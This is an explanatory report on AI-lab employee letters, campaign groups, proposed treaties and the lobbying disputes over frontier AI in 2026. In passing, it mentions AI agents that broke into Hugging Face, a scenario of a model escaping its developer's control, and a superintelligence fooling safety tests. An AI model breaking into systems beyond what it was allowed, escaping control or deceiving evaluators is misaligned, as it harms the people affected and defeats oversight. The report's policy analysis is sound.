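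A large joint letter avoids many of these problems. Signatories keep their shares and don't have to reveal secrets. Each signatory looks less extreme when hundreds of colleagues also sign, and a request that applies to every lab doesn't give the least careful one an advantage.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of about 150 words. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole field together.

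They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their request covers only automated AI development.

The signatories do not say what the tools would be. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on every side. Mowshowitz points to early technical work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a lab reports enough detail about a computation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. An inspector could rerun random samples of the lab's reported work to check whether its reports are accurate.

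If 5% of a lab's reported computations were false and an inspector reran 100 of them chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But this method only checks work that a lab has reported. Inspectors would need another way to find a secret data centre, such as tracking chip sales.

#### Who wrote and signed it

It is unclear who wrote the first draft. The campaign group Encode AI helped organise the appeal, and Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nate Soares of MIRI guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought over it.

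It is also unclear how the organisers checked that signatories worked where they said they did. They knew the identity of at least one person listed under a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed with his real name, and that the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to list him as roon.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the total on launch day. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison gave 1,324 in early August. The list that akrolsmir copied on launch day breaks down by employer as follows:

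| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Anthropic had the most signatories despite being much smaller than Google. By one estimate, about a tenth of its staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted that no one from xAI, Elon Musk's lab, had signed.

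Many of the signatories ran the work they were warning about. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao and John Schulman, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines respectively, also signed, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Other signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever as a signatory. Mowshowitz does not list Altman among the OpenAI leaders who signed.

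Some people further down the list later became better known. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee six weeks before he resigned in protest. Daniel Ziegler had signed the Right to Warn letter as a former OpenAI employee and was working at Anthropic by 2026.

#### What the signatories wanted

Seventy people on the launch-day list left public comments, and they interpreted the text differently. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted to be able to slow down if it became dangerous. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing while competitors advanced.

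Others worried about how a pause or new rules would work. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many proposals for a pause would leave too few people in control of AI, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would be bad. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules covered only public models, companies might keep their most capable systems private, beyond independent scrutiny. Joseph Krisciunas, also at OpenAI, called his support conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

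Mowshowitz thinks the drafters chose their words to make this range possible. "Pace" sounds less drastic than "pause", and preparing to act does not commit anyone to acting. He also thinks the phrase about building on existing work to monitor model releases was meant to appeal to the White House. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models. The signatories could therefore present their request as the next step.

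Soares thought the drafters had given up too much. He compared the opening sentence, about a better future that is not guaranteed, to bridge engineers promising a better commute while they argued over how likely the bridge was to collapse. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because the public could take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face breach, while signatories could mean the loss of humanity's future. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

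Mowshowitz liked that sentence better, but thought many people would have refused to sign if it had used the word "stop". The comments support him, since people such as Hadfield and Moore could hardly have signed a demand to stop. They also show that the compromise made the signatures harder to interpret. More than 1,100 people agreed that the option to slow down was worth having, but readers cannot tell from the signatures how many of them fear extinction.

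John Schulman said he signed to help create common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought labs could coordinate once people in different labs, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. A long public list of signatories could make each lab more confident that the others would slow down too. But few signatories decide when a company trains a model. Also, 98% of the launch-day names came from four American companies, so a Chinese lab would learn much less from the list about whether its domestic rivals would slow down.

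### Did the staff move their employers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the appeal. One explanation is that so many employees had signed that their managers could not risk disagreeing. These two companies had the most signatories, which fits this explanation. Their endorsements also let staff who had not yet signed do so without appearing disloyal.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken much of the same position in their June statements on pacing, and Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own June research in support of the request. OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

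The request also suited the companies. It was addressed to the government and required nothing of any lab immediately. It would apply to their rivals too, so neither company would fall behind by agreeing to it. It might also solve a legal problem, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned this obstacle when he explained his support. Fortune reported that the government had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks under export controls. After that, the company may have preferred a planned system to sudden orders.

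The evidence fits this second explanation better. When staff supported SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not, because the bill would have imposed real duties on the companies. In July 2026, a company only had to support something it had already said it wanted. A much better test of staff influence would be whether a company accepts a burdensome rule it had previously opposed.

The companies may still have been sincere. Amodei signed by name, and a government that could pace automated AI research could also restrict Anthropic. Staff may also have influenced their employers before June, in internal discussions that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI helped with the wording, which suggests that its managers and staff worked on the text together and makes it hard to say which side persuaded the other.

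One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the appeal would work, because he thought staff letters do best when they put pressure on the signatories' own managers. He cited the letter to restore Altman as a success. He thought the US government would not give international bodies control over a military technology, and recalled how little influence physicists had gained over nuclear weapons by signing letters. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed. He wrote that officials know they can't tell which technical warnings matter, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. Both could be right, since an official may use the letter to justify a step that its signatories could not have forced.

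The digital rights group Fight for the Future objects to letting the companies set the terms. Its director, Evan Greer, was responding to the calls for a slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk made in September, not to the July appeal. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she says people should believe the executives about the danger but not trust the industry to regulate itself. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, and to write strict rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

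Some of Greer's criticism also applies to *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories asked for government action, not self-regulation, but OpenAI helped word the request, and even the most junior signatories may own shares in the companies that new rules would affect. The appeal does not mention a role for the public or for people AI has already harmed. It also does not mention open models, whose files anyone can download. A system for pacing the frontier might have to restrict these models, and Willison reports that Anthropic felt the need to say that same month that it had never advocated a ban.

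Greer's fear that politicians will defer to the companies has some basis. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine or aircraft.

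Staff have used the same methods to oppose military contracts, where their demands cost their employers more. In 2018, Google employees circulated an open letter and questioned executives at company meetings over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that the military would not use Google's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. IPS Journal reports that UK staff at Google DeepMind decided to unionise soon afterwards, partly over military uses. Google signed a Pentagon deal anyway. Refusing a contract is a clearer demand than a request for future tools, because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals and its staff can easily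 see whether it has. But the work may simply go to another company. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed its AI to be used in autonomous weapons, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

### September 2026

Much of the organising around the public appeal in July took place in private. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of the leading labs for a report that The Irish Times republished in September 2026. Nine of them said that the Hugging Face breach had led staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to meet and discuss what to do. Many at those meetings agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, and some researchers set up groups to work for lasting safeguards.

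Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought these conversations into the open. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another thought it was good that Coxon had, in effect, made the chat public. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts in office messaging channels that their employers may be able to read, in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

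Six of the employees told the newspaper that some workers were now asking senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. This went well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down later. The workers were also asking people who could act without waiting for the US government.

Others spoke out under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Both had signed the July appeal, so they already shared some of Coxon's concerns before he left, but their new statements were much blunter than the appeal.

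That week, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would be normal practice until the industry had widely recognised safety standards, according to two people at the meeting. Amodei published his own call for slower development on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The timing suggests pressure from staff may have mattered, but both companies had discussed coordinated pacing for months, and the breach had alarmed executives as well as staff.

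The executives also had reasons to delay, including their planned share offerings and competition from Chinese start-ups. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause. Staff can argue with their managers about the financial reasons, but persuading a chief executive would not change antitrust law.

Most of the newspaper's evidence comes from people who would not give their names. A dozen people in several companies are enough to show that organising was under way, but not how many of their thousands of colleagues took part. Two of them said workers joked about losing count of the open letters they had signed and the AI safety chats they had joined. This suggests many overlapping groups of colleagues rather than a single organisation.

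On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on social media. It had started as a small informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin said people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and urged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

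The coalition's aim is narrower than a global slowdown, which may make it more practical. A company can claim that rivals prevent it from pausing, but it has a weaker excuse for breaking its own safety policy. Employees are also well placed to notice when a company breaks a promise. For example, if a lab has promised to test every model before release, the people who run the tests will know whether managers skipped one. They would still need a way to act on this without losing their jobs.

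It is unclear how the coalition would help them do that. It has no easily found website, and its rules, funding and size are unknown. A former employee announced it, so the share of members who still work at a lab is also uncertain.

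## How campaign groups turn warnings into pressure

A signed warning does not oblige anyone to act, so turning it into a political demand means finding a person with power and repeatedly asking them for something specific. Campaign groups do most of this work because they have paid staff. Some have researchers as leaders, including Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

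### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London, begins with private meetings. Its staff write to legislators, most of whom have never worked on AI, and offer a short briefing on the risk of extinction. At the end of the meeting, they ask the legislator to support a public statement. Each new signature makes the next meeting easier, because a nervous politician can see that colleagues in the same party have already signed.

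Between late 2024 and May 2025, one ControlAI adviser briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and found that few knew much about the risks. By December 2025, more than 100 legislators had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, they would be only about 7% of its roughly 1,450 members.

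These legislators asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the Labour Party had promised before it won the 2024 election. The government had not introduced a bill when the list passed 100 names. ControlAI wants much more, including a UK law prohibiting superintelligence and a "kill-switch" amendment, according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to the campaign groups. A modest request probably attracts more politicians, but its supporters have not agreed to a prohibition.

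### Public protest

People whom companies and ministers would not invite to a meeting can still protest. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to demonstrate outside AI companies. In June 2025 about 60 of them gathered at Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested powerful models for danger. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

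Sixty protesters can't do much to a company of Google's size by themselves. But legislators could compare the promise with the publication dates and judge for themselves, which they couldn't do with a general demand to pause AI worldwide. The campaign therefore took its complaint from a street protest to Parliament, though Google conceded nothing.

Anthropic has also been a target. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz told readers about a protest at the company on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. It is unclear who organised it or how many people came.

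### A book and a draft treaty

MIRI has tried to persuade the public of its whole argument. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI models through training and so cannot choose what goals the models end up with, and that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would take the resources people need to live. The book became a New York Times bestseller, which is good evidence of public interest, though not necessarily of agreement.

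Two months later Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement to put the book's conclusion into practice. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agreed to the limits.
2. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use.
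3. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under supervision.
4. Governments would ban research that made it easier to build superintelligence or harder to verify the agreement.

The limits on chips and training support each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so someone secretly using 16 of them would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ calculations. In practice it would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed. But a better training method could produce a dangerous model with far fewer calculations, so the drafters also want to restrict research.

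The proposed limits would stop companies from training new models on anything like the current scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the maximum computation the proposal would allow. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to agree to this.

The Dossier's columnist calls the plan "a complete tyranny over the AI ecosystem", because governments would control chips and decide what scientists may study. The plan does include those powers, and whether they are justified depends mostly on the size of the risk. In Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Soares said that if he is right, no one will survive, whichever company builds superintelligence first. He compared the race to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should brake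 before they argue about the exact odds of going over. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will doubt that comparison and see only the plan's drawbacks.

### Advertising and online creators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertises to the public under the slogan "Protect What's Human". It is unclear how many people the adverts have reached, and even a large audience would not show that the adverts worked, since viewers may ignore them or already agree with them.

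A better test would be to show the adverts in randomly chosen places and compare opinion there with elsewhere. This takes large surveys. If FLI questioned 1,000 people in each group and found 53% support among those who saw the adverts and 50% among those who didn't, the gap could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is more than four points.

Team Human asks viewers to sign as well as watch. The request comes from popular online creators, whose audiences already trust them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* puts the creators' combined following at more than 300 million subscribers, including 83 million for Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos. The number of individuals is lower because people often subscribe to several channels. The number of people who have signed is unknown.

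Signers say that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". They also give a postcode so Team Human can send each signature to the signer's own representative, which matters because politicians listen most to people who can vote for them. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

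The creators had different reasons for signing. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. All three can support a slowdown, but a law against AI-generated misinformation might satisfy Hoyos without slowing AI development.

Team Human's signatories have asked only for a slowdown, but its organisers want more. Their plan includes tracking AI chips and setting up an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and they say they are joining FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

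### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a statement against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns people about self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power.

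The organisers acknowledge in a short introduction that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch and signed the statement, makes this argument at more length in *Anthropic delenda est*. She accuses the company of spreading the idea that superintelligence is safe to build as long as Anthropic builds it. If she is right, a reputation for safety can make the whole race look more acceptable. But the campaign could also help a less careful company if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals.

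The National initially counted at least 80 signatories, and an early copy of the list has 92. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The early names include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The leaders of FLI, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI signed, as did Geoffrey Irving and the former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are not on the early list, and it is unclear whether CAIS asked them.

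#### Does Anthropic race to build what it warns about?

Anthropic's own statements support much of this charge. In June 2026 the company warned that full recursive self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. According to Mint, its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. Mint also reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

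FLI's Max Tegmark went further, telling The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improvement in public but boast about it to investors "in private". Yet the passage about the virtuous cycle comes from a public filing. A company selling shares has to describe its business to investors, so the filing alone does not show that Anthropic is hiding its plans.

Dario Amodei denies that Anthropic is going as fast as it can. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing he compared AI development to a car that once went 60 miles an hour and could now reach 200. He said Anthropic had in effect decided to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model properly. The article also cites a finding by METR that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both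 accounts can be true, since a company can hold back and still speed up, as Amodei's car does in going from 60 to 90.

#### Did it quietly weaken its safety pledges?

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly weakened a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. When the company introduced the policy in 2023, it said it would have to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety rules. Exame reports that the company will now consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

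Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are level, and each finds that its next model needs safeguards the lab doesn't have. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to stop, but its 2026 policy doesn't commit it to stopping, because it isn't ahead. If OpenAI followed the same rule, it could also continue, and the two labs would race even though both saw the danger.

Anthropic argued, as it usually does, that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The new policy also promises public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and safety efforts that match or exceed those of competitors. The company published the change, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan defended it in an interview with *Time*, denying that it was a U-turn.

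Other critics think Anthropic never deserved its reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has argued that even the original policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. She described the February change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Her criticism is almost the opposite of CAIS's, since CAIS valued the promise to pause.

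#### Did it lobby for self-serving rules?

CAIS says that Anthropic resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety, and the AEGIS Act. There is good evidence that Anthropic weakened SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove much of the power the bill would have given the state to act before any harm occurred. The legislators made some of the changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious approval.

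Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad, but the company supported the version New York adopted. According to Exame, CAIS's explanation is that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists ones that would limit its plans.

A leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill, which Anthropic had shown to congressional offices, gives more direct evidence of what the company wants. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

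Independent evaluators would test the labs and their models, and would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason not to upset the lab.

The word "imminent" is a serious limit for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. If evaluators found that a model could probably help build an uncontrollable successor in two years, the government might be unable to block the model because the possible harm, though enormous, wouldn't be imminent.

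*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the draft drew criticism as soon as it leaked. Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals the company had promoted publicly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that a circulated draft becomes a starting point for negotiations and so shows what Anthropic would settle for.

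Anthropic tried to shape laws in its favour, and it asked for weaker powers than its critics wanted. It is harder to establish that this was self-serving, because the rules would bind Anthropic too, and a company can honestly believe that the rules it finds convenient are also good.

#### Why supporters of faster AI signed

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement and posts as Beff Jezos, signed alongside people who want to ban superintelligence. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon worries about Anthropic's growing power and fears it will use safety rules to hold back competitors. He has also blamed the company, without public evidence, for the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

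The phrase "self-serving regulation" can mean opposite things. CAIS thinks the rules Anthropic supports are too weak to stop the company, while Verdon thinks they would stop everyone else. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a charge like Verdon's in 2025, accusing Clark of "regulatory capture" based on fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere.

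Open-source developers have their own reason to object, because rules written for large companies can make it hard to release a model for anyone to use. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes such models, was among the first signatories. So was Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and left in 2025.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Hendrycks admitted the signatories "disagree on almost everything", but said they all saw the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance was for the greater good. People who fear extinction and people who fear regulation can both object to one company having too much power, but this is their only clear point of agreement. Verdon would probably oppose almost any law that CAIS proposed to solve the problem.

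Some critics of Anthropic did not sign. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, agrees that the company is seeking power but found the wording too strong. Hendrycks said that many safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or funding. Nobody can check this without knowing which groups he meant.

#### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National. At the opening of trading the next day, Amodei said the company would pace its training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence ...". He did not present this as an answer to the statement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Amodei later replied at length on Twitter to critics who accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, a related but separate accusation.

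Anthropic had already answered a similar charge in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. It told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence, although it had removed the promise to pause from that policy seven months earlier. Anthropic has still paused some work since then. On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to recent decisions to hold back models that failed their safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

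Investors seem to have ignored the campaign. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, and its market value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion on the first day. Tegmark had urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", but the signatories made no specific request. They could have asked investors to demand that Anthropic restore its promise to pause. That would have given the company something definite to accept or refuse.

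Six days before the statement, four other groups (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable and the Alliance for Secure AI) had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups accuse the companies of building systems they can neither understand nor control, and call this "blatantly illegal". A judge can order a company to stop, which the statement's signatories cannot do, but the groups must first show that existing law forbids the work.

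### Allies outside AI research

FLI began building a much wider alliance in January 2026, when about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge. This probably helped, since progressive organisers and allies of Donald Trump might have refused to come if they had seen each other's names on the guest list. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, was surprised by the range of people but said they quickly agreed on basic safety concerns.

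The organisers excluded the AI industry. Technology executives had attended the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2017 conference at Asilomar, and Emilia Javorsky of FLI said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Excluding the industry made it harder for critics to call the result a company project, but it also meant that no participant could commit an AI lab to anything.

FLI published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Its principles fall under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and preventing concentrations of power. One principle would prohibit superintelligence until the two conditions in FLI's 2025 statement are met. Others cover children, jobs and companies' legal responsibility.

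The page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows the logos of 42 organisations. They include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main US federation of trade unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Only a few of the 42 work mainly on existential risk. Individual supporters range from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to Bannon. Three of the four groups that sued the labs in November had endorsed the declaration. This suggests the alliance includes groups willing to act, although they might have sued without it.

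A declaration has no staff to carry it out, so a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is meant to do the continuing work. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. FLI's Anthony Aguirre founded it with the businessman Frank McCourt and three others. Its steering committee includes FLI, McCourt's Project Liberty and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council, an Oxford research group on AI governance and the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

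The coalition has five areas of work:

- coordinating policy between US states, national governments and international bodies;
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair;
- helping countries other than the US and China to work together;
- testing which messages move people from concern to action;
- encouraging markets for better AI products.

None of these is a campaign to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI mainly needs better owners and fairer rules could join the coalition without wanting to slow AI down.

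#### What researchers gain and lose

Researchers gain numbers by allying with large membership organisations. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members, who vote and can visit their local representatives, while even the largest AI safety group has only a small staff. Churches and parents' groups also reach people who will never read a technical paper.

They also gain access to both US parties. Most federal laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a bill that only one party supports usually fails. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck can speak to Republican voters who would distrust a Californian computer scientist, and Nader or a union leader can do the same on the left.

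Allying with other groups gives researchers less control over what the alliance asks for. Suppose Congress offers to require labels on AI-generated content and protect children from harmful chatbots if the alliance drops its demand for limits on superintelligence. A parents' group might reasonably accept, since it would get most of what it wanted, but the researchers would have spent their effort on a law that did little to reduce the risk of extinction. A similar problem could arise if a union won protection for its members' jobs.

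Researchers may also lose some authority. Officials listen to them partly because they seem to be reporting evidence without taking a side. A photograph with Bannon could end that impression for many Democrats, and one with Nader could do the same for many Republicans. Having both men in the alliance limits the damage, but it may also make researchers look like politicians to everyone. There is no good evidence yet on the size of this effect.

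Opponents have begun to attack the campaigners' motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. He argues that industry insiders and political groups have helped spread the accusation. Johnston runs a campaign group and signed the MisAnthropic statement two months later, so he is not a neutral observer. He accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that they also deserve scrutiny.

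### What the groups ultimately want

The groups can march together and still want very different laws. Suppose a lab has passed every safety test anyone has devised and wants to train a more capable model. If the government only regulates AI, the lab can start immediately. Under pacing, it can start but may have to go more slowly than it would like. Under a pause, it has to wait until a set date or until a condition is met. Under a prohibition on superintelligence, it can build weaker systems but not superintelligence until the government lifts the ban.

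| Group | Main demand | When labs could go further |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | Safety laws such as SB 53 | At any time, if they follow the rules |
| Team Human | A global slowdown through international agreements | Not specified in the text people sign |
| PauseAI | An international pause on training the most capable models | When developers can show that it is safe |
| FLI | A prohibition on superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in |
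| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Only with strict international control |
| MIRI | A treaty that stops larger training runs and some research | When the risk of catastrophe is gone, which could take decades |

A campaign group may ask for different things from different audiences or at different times. ControlAI asks legislators for regulation but wants a prohibition. In 2023 CAIS asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority, but by 2026 it was collecting signatures for a slowdown. Campaigners can defend this as taking one step at a time. The Dossier's columnist sees a plan to put a small group in charge of everyone's future, and says this applies to Anthropic as much as to the groups that oppose the company.

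That criticism applies most strongly to one of Miotti's proposals, an international consortium that would run "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most of what people can. A single project would end the race, but whoever controlled it would have more power than any company has now. Miotti and the other signatories of the MisAnthropic statement had condemned Anthropic for trying to amass power. MIRI's treaty avoids this danger by stopping everyone, although it still needs inspectors with wide powers.

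In the short term, most of these groups could support the same practical steps. To enforce a speed limit, a pause or a ban, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and have ways to check what a data centre is doing. The groups will face a hard choice if a government offers a weak law that would override stronger ones. Encode AI might accept a good federal safety standard as progress. MIRI doubts that anyone can yet design a test that a superintelligence could not fool, so it thinks a law that lets every lab continue after passing its tests would leave the main danger in place.

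## Who pays for the organising

People who sign warnings about AI are usually unpaid, but campaign groups have to pay for staff, lawyers and advertising. Much of the groups' money comes from a few very rich people and one frontier lab, and some donors have stayed anonymous.

### Why statements are cheap and campaigns are not

In 2014, the year before its first open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had an income of $201,329 and spent only $22,410, according to tax filings published by the news organisation ProPublica. An open letter needs a writer, a web page and someone to check the names. Its most valuable part is the reputation of its signatories, who sign without being paid. If enough of them are famous, newspapers will cover the letter for free.

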